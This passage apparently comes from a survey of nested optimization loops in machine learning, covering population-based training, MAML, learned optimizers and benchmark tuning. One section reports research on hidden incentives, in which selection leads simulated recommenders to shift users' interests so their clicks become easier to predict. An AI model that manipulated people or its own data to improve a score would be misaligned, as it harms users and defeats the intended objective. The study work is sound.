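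On one of those, a mixture of mathematics, science, coding and other tasks, they combined the final population's settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it from scratch. These did better than models with the original settings but worse than the PBT population. The search could also change the temperature at evaluation, which controls how random a model's answers are, while the separate runs kept it fixed. Some of the full method's advantage may therefore come from better evaluation settings, a problem the copying-only version doesn't have.

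### A bias toward quick gains

Like early stopping, PBT favors settings that do well early. The standard example is the learning rate. Lowering it usually improves accuracy at once, but good hand-designed schedules keep it high for much of the run. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) used PBT to tune the learning rate of 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, comparing them every 2,400 steps. PBT cut the rate almost from the start. New networks trained with the resulting schedule reached 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

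The proposed remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group runs ordinary PBT and tends to settle on low learning rates. Networks in a second group are scored on how fast their accuracy improves under the first group's settings, which extra learners measure by copying their weights and training the copies. A network that has trained at a high learning rate can score well despite mediocre current accuracy if it improves quickly once the rate drops. When one of these extra learners overtakes its counterpart in the first group, its weights replace the counterpart's. The schedules found this way reached 76.5%, roughly matching the hand-tuned schedule. The method relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will finish with higher accuracy.

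Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, consider that a strong assumption and trace the bias to the interval. When comparisons are frequent, learners with low learning rates win each round and replace the others, until none that could explore further are left. Repeated cloning also makes the population more alike, which can trap it even when there are no settings to tune. Over long runs, PBT can perform worse than random search. Longer intervals reduce both problems, but they leave bad learners running for longer and allow fewer changes of settings, and an interval as long as the run would turn PBT into random search.

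Their version runs four groups of eight agents and compares agents at intervals ranging from 1 million to 50 million simulated steps, depending on the group. If an agent in a frequently compared group falls behind one from a slower group, it may receive that agent's weights and settings. Slower groups can receive only weights from faster ones, so they don't inherit settings that won through short-term gains. This improved both learning speed and final performance on simulated movement tasks.

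The right interval differs from task to task, and there is no established way to choose it. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) cites earlier work in which no PBT variant consistently beat the others and the interval strongly affected the results. Its algorithm starts with a short interval and restarts with a longer one whenever progress stalls. At each restart, it shrinks the best networks' weights and adds noise to them, but gives half the population new weights. A higher-level search uses the results of earlier restarts to choose some of the new starting settings. With a budget of eight full training runs, the method matched or beat five earlier variants on average across eight tasks.

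### Capture the Flag and an evolved reward

PBT can also change the objective that the inner loop maximizes. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams of two each try to bring the other team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The result of a game is a poor training signal by itself because it gives one piece of feedback for 4,500 actions.

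Each agent therefore had an internal reward, which assigned a value to each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag or seeing the opponents capture one. The two objectives were

inner: maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)

outer: maximize the probability that the agent's team wins

Here ρₜ is the event at time t and w(ρₜ) is its value. The discount factor γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights to maximize the inner objective, while PBT adjusted w and ordinary hyperparameters to win more games.

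The copying rule periodically paired two agents and used chess-style ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. If an agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's network, internal reward and hyperparameters. Read literally, this allows copying even between closely matched agents. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and at least 1,000 games had to pass before the next change. Because these changes were multiplicative, they could not turn a reward into a penalty. The researchers had chosen in advance which events to reward and which to penalize, and the outer loop adjusted the size of each reward or penalty.

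Those values changed over the 450,000 games of training. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often toward the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty. The finished agents beat strong human players, and a team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans.

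To find out how much the evolved reward contributed, Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population with the same simpler network and PBT, but with the game's standard points as a fixed reward. They then tested both populations on an unfamiliar variant with no opponents, in which two teammates fetch flags on new maps. Agents trained with the evolved reward scored 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for those trained with the fixed reward. A more complex network with two timescales of memory raised the score to 37. The test measures navigation and teamwork, not the chance of winning, so it is indirect evidence about the outer objective.

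An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, but it also trained against copies of itself without PBT, so its failure doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved internal reward.

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to two-against-two soccer with a population of 32 agents. PBT quickly reduced the importance of an internal reward for moving toward the ball, and agents that had at first crowded around the ball spread out and made long passes. PBT also adjusted the discount factors. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, but almost none at 0.9. In a version where each reward had its own discount factor, the factors for scoring and conceding goals rose during training, so the outer loop made the agents more far-sighted by changing their objective.

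### When selection reveals a hidden incentive

An outer loop can produce far-sighted behavior even if the inner objective covers only the present. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this in two deliberately simple tests. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users hidden if the learner behaves as though that incentive did not exist.

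In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random targets that both average zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. The best prediction for the current step is therefore zero for both. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first target will be exactly zero on the next step and so perfectly predictable. If both targets normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2. A learner that always predicts zero for the first target and slightly more than 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to its loss on the second target but removes the loss of 1 on the first, so its average loss is about 1.25.

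Gradient descent doesn't find this strategy, because it uses only the loss on the current step. On average, the gradient pulls the second prediction back toward zero, whatever its value. The benefit comes one step later, through a change in the data that the gradient doesn't account for.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
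|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the next reward by one point. An agent that always defects gets −½ per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with a discount factor of zero, so that only the immediate reward counted. An agent that behaves as intended should therefore defect.

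With plain training, learners almost never pursued the delayed benefit in either test, but with PBT they often did. PBT could only adjust the learning rate and copy weights, and it scored each learner on its loss or reward at the last step of the interval. The loss function and discount factor stayed the same. The effect was stronger with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to act, and with large populations, which are more likely to include an unusual learner that happens to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

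Cooperation is easy to explain when the interval is longer than one step. A learner's earlier actions affect the reward at the end of the interval, so cooperators tend to score better and PBT copies them. But cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step, even though PBT then evaluated each agent on one immediate reward, which defecting always increases.

PBT compares different agents, not different actions by the same agent. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it gets 0. A habitual defector gets −½, because it gains half a point by defecting now but loses a full point for having defected on the previous step.

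Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and get 0. If one switches to defecting, it gets ½ on that step, and PBT replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. On the next step, the new defector gets ½ and the original one gets −½, so PBT replaces the original with a copy of the new one, which changes nothing. By the payoff table, both then get −½ while the three cooperators still get 0. PBT then replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators, and defection disappears.

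Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms by which PBT could lead agents to cooperate. PBT may optimize over a longer interval than the inner loop does, and it may exploit the correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous action. They tested each mechanism separately. To test the first, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximize total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected under the first mechanism.

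To test the correlation on its own, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the immediate rewards that followed each action. Because a defector has usually defected before, its average for defecting includes many rewards of −½, which can make defecting look no better than cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into mostly cooperating. This required a particular starting point, with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without it, the agents always learned to defect. These experiments show that either mechanism can produce cooperation without the other, but not how much each contributes to the effect of PBT.

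### Context swapping and the simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called context swapping, which places N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the reward goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Because cooperating improves a rival's score, PBT no longer favors it. This works fully only if there are more copies than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before PBT compares scores.

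In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of plain training. It worked less well with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation.

A simulated news recommender was a less artificial test, but still a crude one. A small network predicted which of ten types of article a user would click. Showing a user group one type of article increased the group's interest in it, and groups that liked what they saw visited more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders, with or without PBT, and repeated the experiment 20 times. PBT compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and copied the more accurate ones. It did not tune any settings, so any effect had to come from selecting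 weights.

PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and their interests change faster and further. Some of this change would have happened without PBT, since the simulation guarantees that recommendations affect users, and the audience usually narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps. When recommenders of equal accuracy are compared, those trained with PBT caused more change than the others above about 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The threshold is hard to interpret because changing the users also makes them easier to predict, so high accuracy may be partly a result of the change.

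Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes when the recommenders used PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping doesn't suit this environment. The copies start with identical users but diverge, so a recommender that moves between them keeps encountering users who require different predictions.

### How far the toy results reach

The two simple tests show that adding an outer loop can reverse a learner's behavior while its loss or reward stays the same, but not how often this happens in practice. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has only one adjustable number, and the effect was strongest in conditions unlike ordinary uses of PBT. For comparison, the language-model population had eight learners, and the Capture the Flag agents played at least 1,000 games between changes.

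The incentive also requires that a learner's outputs affect the data it sees later, and that the benefit return to the same learner, or its copies, in time to affect the outer score. A recommender that keeps learning from the same users can make its future data easier, but a translation model that trains on a fixed collection of sentences cannot. The studies of PBT variants described above measured performance, so we cannot tell from a higher score whether a learner got better at its task or made the task easier.

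## Meta-learning: optimizing the learning procedure itself

In meta-learning, the outer loop produces part of the learning procedure, whereas population-based training adjusts a procedure that people designed. The outer loop may produce the initial weights, the rule that updates them, or a network that learns as it runs without changing its weights. In each case, the inner loop learns a single task, and the outer loop scores the results across many tasks so that what it produces will also work on new ones.

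### A starting point for the weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method known as MAML. It looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps, on a handful of examples, are enough to learn a new task. Write θ for the starting weights and Lᵢ for the loss on task i. The inner loop takes a step on each task separately:

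θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then moves the starting point to reduce the total loss after those steps:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The inner step and the outer score use different examples from the same task, so the outer loop favors starting points that generalize from little data.

A small example has two tasks and one weight, θ. The losses are θ² for task A and 4(θ − 3)² for task B, and the inner learning rate α is 0.1. An inner step on task A changes θ to 0.8θ. An inner step on task B moves θ 80% of the way to 3, because that loss is steeper. The losses after the step are 0.64θ² and 0.16(θ − 3)².

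| Starting weight | Total loss before the inner step | Total loss after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4, the best for ordinary joint training | 7.20 | 3.74 |
| 0.6, the best for MAML | 23.40 | 1.15 |

MAML's starting point is much worse before any learning. MAML places it far from the solution to task B because a single step can fix most of that error, and close to the solution to task A because a step there achieves little.

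The outer gradient takes a lot of computation because it passes through the inner step. By the chain rule, the derivative of Lᵢ(θᵢ′) with respect to the starting weight is Lᵢ′(θᵢ′) · (1 − αLᵢ″(θ)), which contains a second derivative. A "first-order" version of MAML reduces the computation by dropping the second factor. In the example, it would settle at a starting weight of 1.5, where the loss after the step is 1.80.

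In Finn and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut barely affected accuracy. On MiniImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, the network had to learn to distinguish five new classes from one labeled example of each. Full MAML classified 48.7% of images correctly and the first-order version 48.1%, compared with 28.9% for fine-tuning a pretrained network. With five examples per class, both versions reached about 63.1%. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of this type are nearly linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero.

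Finn et al. also used MAML to train a small network on sine waves of varying height and phase. Given five points from a new wave, all in one half of the input range, the network could infer the other half of the wave. An ordinary network pretrained on the same waves could not, because different waves had given it contradictory targets for the same input. The MAML network also kept improving after the first gradient step, although the outer loop had only measured its performance after one step.

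### How much MAML's inner loop does

MAML might work because the inner loop quickly changes the network's internal features to suit each task, or because the outer loop has already found features that suit all of them. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* by removing parts of the inner loop. They distinguish the network's final layer, or head, from the layers below it. The head has to change between tasks because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

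The table gives their accuracies on MiniImageNet, with five classes and either one or five labeled examples of each.

| Layers the inner loop changes in training | Layers it changes on new tasks | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| All | Head only | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only | Head only | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Head only | None | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| None | None | 38.3% | 43.0% |
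| Untrained network | None | 32.9% | 43.2% |

Freezing the lower layers on new tasks lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Training without adapting those layers worked nearly as well and made each training step 1.7 times as fast. The head was also unnecessary on new tasks. Without it, the network classifies an image by comparing its features with those of the labeled examples, which takes no gradient steps.

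Most of the performance that people had attributed to the inner loop therefore came from the outer loop. But the fifth row shows that the inner loop still mattered during training. Training without any inner steps lowered accuracy by about 10 points with one example and 19 with five, and the five-example result was no better than an untrained network's. Adapting the head to each training task evidently helped the outer loop find good features in the layers below. Removing the inner loop only after training would not have revealed this contribution.

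These benchmarks also make it easy to reuse features, since the new tasks come from the same dataset as the training tasks. Tasks that needed different features would require more adaptation in the inner loop.

Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019) found in *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* that MAML adapts better with deep networks even when the tasks need only shallow ones. Adding linear layers near the output also helped, although these layers don't let the network represent anything new. They attribute this to the upper layers reshaping the gradients that reach the lower ones, much as a separate optimizer would. If so, MAML's starting weights also contain part of an update rule.

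### Learned update rules

A learned optimizer replaces the update rule itself with a neural network. In the version by Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(∇f(θₜ), hₜ; φ)

where g is the learned optimizer, φ stands for its weights and hₜ is its memory of earlier gradients. The outer loop adjusts φ by gradient descent to reduce the sum of the inner losses over a run. The same small network handles every inner weight separately, so it can be applied to models of any size.

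This optimizer beat standard ones with tuned learning rates at training a small network to recognize handwritten digits. It still beat them in runs twice as long as those it had trained on, and on networks with twice as many units or a second hidden layer. But it failed when Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input.

Later projects used many more training tasks. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks (*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, 2020). Differentiating through long training runs is compute-intensive and unstable, so they used evolution strategies, which estimate the gradient from scores alone. The method runs the inner loop with a small random change to φ and again with the opposite change, then moves φ toward whichever did better.

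The outer objective in this project was loss on held-out data, which visibly affected the learned update rule. Metz and colleagues applied the optimizer to the function ½(x − y)², which is zero wherever x equals y. Starting from (3, 1), a standard optimizer goes to the nearest such point, (2, 2). The learned optimizer also moves toward the line of solutions but then drifts along it to (0, 0), as if the loss included a penalty on large weights. Such penalties often improve held-out performance, and the outer loop had apparently built one into the update rule. The outer loop therefore influenced which solution the inner loop reached, even though all the solutions had the same inner loss.

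The largest attempt at a learned optimizer was *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). Training it took about 4,000 TPU-months, using between 1,000 and 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI processors) for four weeks. On 83 small test tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than the standard optimizer Adam with a tuned learning rate, and was more than four times as fast on about half of them. On over 85% of the tasks, a single run with VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs with different settings of another hand-designed optimizer.

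VeLO's outer objective was the training loss at the end of the run, and its behavior reflects this. The user specifies the number of steps in advance, and VeLO raises its step sizes early in the run and reduces them later. The loss may stop falling or even rise partway through, then drops sharply just before the end.

Outside its training tasks, VeLO was much less reliable. It fell behind ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights, and training was unstable on a language model with 8 billion weights. Its results worsened as runs approached 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs used to train it. It had trouble continuing a run beyond the specified end. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

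*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reported less favorable results from an independent test. It compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task and was not faster overall. The planned number of training steps, which VeLO takes as an input, also needed tuning. Setting it for a run of 75% of the allowed time helped VeLO reach the target training loss on one task but made it miss the target on another.

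To justify the compute used in the outer loop, a learned optimizer has to save at least as much on new problems, because the training tasks already have good solutions by the time its training ends.

### Why short trials favor small steps

An outer loop may need thousands of inner runs, so it usually scores short ones. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that scoring short runs biases the outer loop toward learning rates that are too small. The paper explains this with a "noisy quadratic", a bowl-shaped loss whose gradients contain random errors, like those from small batches of data. Population-based training has a similar bias, which makes it cut learning rates too early.

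Suppose that in one direction the bowl has curvature h and its minimum is at zero. The noise makes the minimum appear to be at a random point c, with mean zero and variance σ². A step with learning rate α then gives

θ ← (1 − αh)θ + αhc

If A is the average of θ², it changes as follows:

A ← (1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is new error from the noise. This direction adds ½hA to the loss, plus a constant that the learning rate does not affect.

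For example, a bowl might have a steep direction with h = 1, σ² = 1 and A = 1, and a shallow one with h = 0.01, no noise and A = 100. Each contributes 0.5 to the initial loss. A learning rate of 0.5 halves the steep part in one step, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.5. A rate of 1 leaves the steep part unchanged, because it removes the old error but noise adds the same amount back. The shallow part shrinks by at most 2% at either rate, so an outer loop that looks one step ahead chooses a rate close to 0.5. In the next two steps it chooses about 0.34 and 0.26, because noise matters more as the remaining error shrinks. The rate soon becomes too low to make much progress in the shallow direction.

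The alternative is to keep the rate at 1 for 190 steps, accept the noise, and then lower it to 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11 over the last ten.

| Schedule | Loss after 10 steps | After 190 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rate for the next step | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Rate of 1, lowered over the last ten steps | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The second schedule has a higher loss than the first for 190 steps but finishes with about an eighth of the first's loss. An outer loop that compared the two at any point before the learning rate dropped would pick the wrong schedule.

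Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. The schedule optimized for the loss one step ahead ended with a loss of 63.9, compared with 42.2 for the best fixed learning rate and 4.25 for a schedule optimized for the final loss. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually present in neural network training.

It also appeared in a small network for recognizing digits. Wu and colleagues tuned the starting learning rate and how fast it decayed, first scoring runs after 100 steps and then after 20,000. They then trained with each schedule for 20,000 steps. The schedule tuned on 100-step runs ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the other's, although the difference in classification errors was smaller.

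A more thorough search doesn't help, because the score is wrong. In some of Wu and colleagues' early experiments, a weak outer loop got stuck on settings that happened to work well in long runs. A better search would have left them for settings with better short-run scores. When the outer objective is a poor proxy, optimizing it harder can make the final network worse.

### Cheaper optimizers and longer runs

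Recent learned optimizers take far less compute to train than VeLO. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained one in 4.5 GPU-hours on four simple image-classification tasks, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. It still beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW at training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times as large as the models in its training tasks. It also did well in a 50,000-step run on ImageNet.

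Celo2 learns only the update rule and leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user. Its predecessor, Celo, also learned a schedule and failed on large tasks. This fits Wu and colleagues' analysis, since short-horizon bias mainly distorts step size. An outer loop that doesn't control the overall step size can learn from short runs with less risk.

People still supply much of the procedure. Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size and uses a step from Muon that evens out each matrix of updates. A simpler version without the Muon step also trained a smaller language model stably, but not as well. In the comparisons, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each optimizer and used a hand-designed schedule.

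One way to deal with short horizons is to leave out the schedule. Another is to change where the inner runs begin, as Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) did in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. If every run starts from random weights, the outer loop learns mostly from the first steps of training. Their method, ELO, saves the point in each run where the loss was lowest, just before progress stalled or reversed, and starts many later runs from there.

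Too many of these restarts made the outer loop unstable. ELO therefore has the learned optimizer imitate AdamW or Muon at first, then gradually shifts to rewarding it for reducing the loss. A version of Celo2 trained this way beat tuned AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, Muon did best, although ELO still improved on the original Celo2. On ImageNet, the learned optimizers overfitted with the data-augmentation settings that suited AdamW and needed stronger augmentation.

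Other results on long runs are mixed. Training an optimizer only on short runs is a handicap, but good design can sometimes overcome it. In the tests for *PyLO* (2025), a software library for learned optimizers, VeLO was competitive with Adam on image and language models, while µLO, an optimizer trained on shorter runs than VeLO, did badly as training went on. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer that was trained only on 160-step runs and still worked for 100,000 steps on new language tasks. In the main tests it did not update the models' input and output layers, but training also converged when it updated every layer.

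### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The optimizers above determine how to reduce a given loss. In reinforcement learning, people also have to design the targets that an agent learns from, such as estimates of future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes an outer loop that finds this part of the procedure.

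Each agent outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a set of predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. A second network takes the agent's recent experience as input and outputs targets for both the policy and the predictions. Gradient descent moves the agent toward these targets, and the outer loop adjusts the second network so that agents trained this way earn more reward. Many agents learn in parallel in different environments, and their combined experience trains this second network, which they all share.

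The first version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that new agents trained with it scored 13.86 on those same games, higher than with any hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which is better evidence of generality because these benchmarks played no part in its discovery. A second version, Disco103, was discovered using 103 environments and was stronger still, much as Metz and colleagues' optimizers had improved with more training tasks.

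Oh and colleagues found that some of the predictions did acquire a meaning, carrying information about large rewards in the near future and about how random the agent's choices would soon be. Nobody had specified either as a target. The outer loop scored only reward, and predicting these things apparently helped the agent earn it.

### Learning in a network's activations

In the third design, the weights don't change while the network learns a new task. The deliberately trained inner learners that Hubinger and colleagues cite are of this kind, and come from two 2016 papers, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* by Wang and colleagues and RL² by Duan and colleagues. Both used recurrent networks, whose activations (the numbers passing through the network) carry information from one step to the next. The network receives its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs. Its activations persist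 while it works on one task and reset when the next one starts. Gradient descent is the outer loop, changing the weights only between tasks to raise the total reward earned within a task.

Suppose a player must choose between two slot machines, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10% of the time, and the better machine varies at random from task to task. A player that always uses the left machine wins half the time on average. A player that stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss soon plays the better machine 90% of the time and wins 82% of the time. A recurrent network can follow this rule with fixed weights because it only has to remember its last action and whether it won.

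The name RL² reflects the claim that reinforcement learning had produced a network that does reinforcement learning. Success on new tasks with fixed weights is good evidence that the network learns, but it doesn't establish that the network searches for actions that score well on an internal objective, as a mesa-optimizer would. The stay-or-switch rule, for example, learns which machine is better without any search. Hubinger and colleagues called this research the closest machine learning had then come to producing mesa-optimizers, which is a weaker claim than saying it had produced them.

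In MAML, people specify both the inner and outer losses. With a recurrent network, they specify only the outer reward, so any objective the inner learner has must come from training. MAML can also keep taking ordinary gradient steps if a new task proves difficult, whereas a recurrent network has only the learning procedure that its weights encode. In one comparison by Finn and colleagues, which used handwritten characters with one example per class, MAML reached 89.7% accuracy with a simple network, while an earlier recurrent design with an added memory reached 82.8%.

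### Nested Learning

Behrouz and colleagues' *Nested Learning* describes both linear attention and the optimizer as inner learning loops. In this view, the optimizer's internal state is a memory that stores gradients.

Momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, shows how this works. It keeps a running total of past gradients,

m ← μm + g

and updates the weights with m instead of the latest gradient g. The same formula is one gradient step on m, with learning rate 1, for the loss

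−⟨m, g⟩ + ½(1 − μ)‖m‖²

The first term moves m toward the new gradient, and the second shrinks the contribution of old ones. On this description, momentum is a small learner inside the larger one, with a short memory. With μ = 0.9, a gradient's contribution falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 steps.

Behrouz and colleagues used the idea to design new systems. If momentum is a simple memory, a small neural network might store gradients better. If levels differ in how often they update, a model could have several groups of layers that update at different rates, rather than one set of weights that stays fixed after training. Their model, Hope, combines a range of update speeds with a layer that learns to modify itself, and it did better on language tasks than standard Transformers of similar size.

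As with linear attention, the loss is only the analyst's description. Any change x ← x + u is a gradient step on the loss −⟨x, u⟩ if one treats u as fixed, so even changes to a thermostat's setting or a bank balance would count as gradient descent.

Two components can also update at different speeds without either one optimizing the other. MAML's outer loop scores the inner loop's results and adjusts the starting point accordingly, whereas a momentum term updates on every step but doesn't compare the results of different ways of learning. The framework's more testable contribution is its proposal to give parts of a model different update speeds, and Hope's results are some evidence for it. Changing only the update speeds would give stronger evidence than comparing whole architectures.

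## Research iteration: how a field selects its methods

A new design such as Hope survives if other researchers adopt it. In this outermost loop, researchers evaluate whole methods through benchmarks and peer review, and later projects pick up the winners from papers, code and default settings. One step usually takes months and can contain many training runs, including whole hyperparameter searches.

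### Graduate student descent

Machine-learning researchers jokingly call the human version of this search *graduate student descent*. Wiktionary defines it as choosing hyperparameters by hand in an ad hoc way, as a graduate student might have to, and credits the phrase to David McAllester. People also use it for the search for new methods. The tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* presents theory as a way to skip some generations of that search.

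Research resembles an optimizer in having explicit scores. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), beating earlier benchmark results has become the main way to justify a new algorithm and the "iron rule" of machine learning. Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers may do anything with the training data but compete to rank first on a shared test set. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone.

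The loop selects among informed guesses and nobody computes a gradient, so "descent" is the wrong word for it. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, began as a course project at the University of Toronto. AdamW came from an attempt to fix a problem that regularization, a guard against overfitting, caused late in training. Muon came out of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with ideas crowdsourced on Twitter. A good guess can make a lot of selection unnecessary, so counting the methods researchers tried does not show how much of the improvement came from selection.

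Because the field has no single objective, reviewers and users can disagree about a method. Reviewers rejected the AdamW paper three times. According to the final review, earlier versions had lacked theoretical justification, but the paper was accepted because so many other groups had found that the method worked.

Combining several benchmarks into one score doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. A has the better average rank, 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now add a weaker model that comes last on the three tasks A wins and ranks between B and A on the other two. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular language-model benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way.

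A third difference is that researchers report their results selectively. Population-based training scores every network, including the failures. A researcher who tries ten ideas may publish only the one that worked, so other groups can't learn from the nine failures and may repeat them. The published result is also more likely than a typical result to have benefited from luck. The tutorial describes a huge literature of optimizers that work in the papers that introduced them, but most of these optimizers have not replaced Adam.

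### How uneven tuning looks like progress

A new method needs its own hyperparameters, and its inventors have every reason to tune them carefully. They have less reason to tune the method they hope to beat, so they often run it with settings from an earlier paper. Write F for the validation loss. The improvement they report is then the sum of two parts:

F(old, inherited settings) − F(new, tuned) = [F(old, inherited settings) − F(old, tuned)] + [F(old, tuned) − F(new, tuned)]

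The first bracket is the benefit of tuning the old method, and only the second is an advantage of the new one. If the new method were an exact copy of the old one, the second bracket would be zero, but the first could still make the copy look like an advance.

In one example from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), tuning reduced AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. An optimizer that reached 3.250 would seem to beat the untuned AdamW by 0.048, but tuning AdamW would remove 0.035 of that gap, leaving a real advantage of 0.013.

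Researchers have found this problem repeatedly. Li and Talwalkar's random search did about as well as specialized architecture search when given a similar budget. In a large comparison of optimizers that first appeared in 2020, Schmidt and colleagues found that newer methods did not consistently beat Adam, that the best choice depended on the problem, and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. In 2024, AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, included a track for methods that tune themselves. Only one entry in that track beat the AdamW baseline, and it was a version of AdamW with different step sizes.

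Wen and colleagues tested whether the same was true of newer optimizers for language models, many of which had been reported to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several of the earlier papers had used settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 for their AdamW baseline, a model with about 100 million weights. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as had been reported for most of the new optimizers.

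They then compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. This search would have taken too much compute for the largest models, so they fitted formulas to the best settings at smaller sizes and extrapolated. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights lowered the loss by at most about 0.003 compared with the formula's settings.

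To measure an optimizer's speedup, they estimated how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. If the optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW needed 13 billion, the speedup would be 1.3. The table gives their results for four of the optimizers.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Measured on models up to 520 million weights | Measured at 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
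| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | No significant speedup | Not tested |

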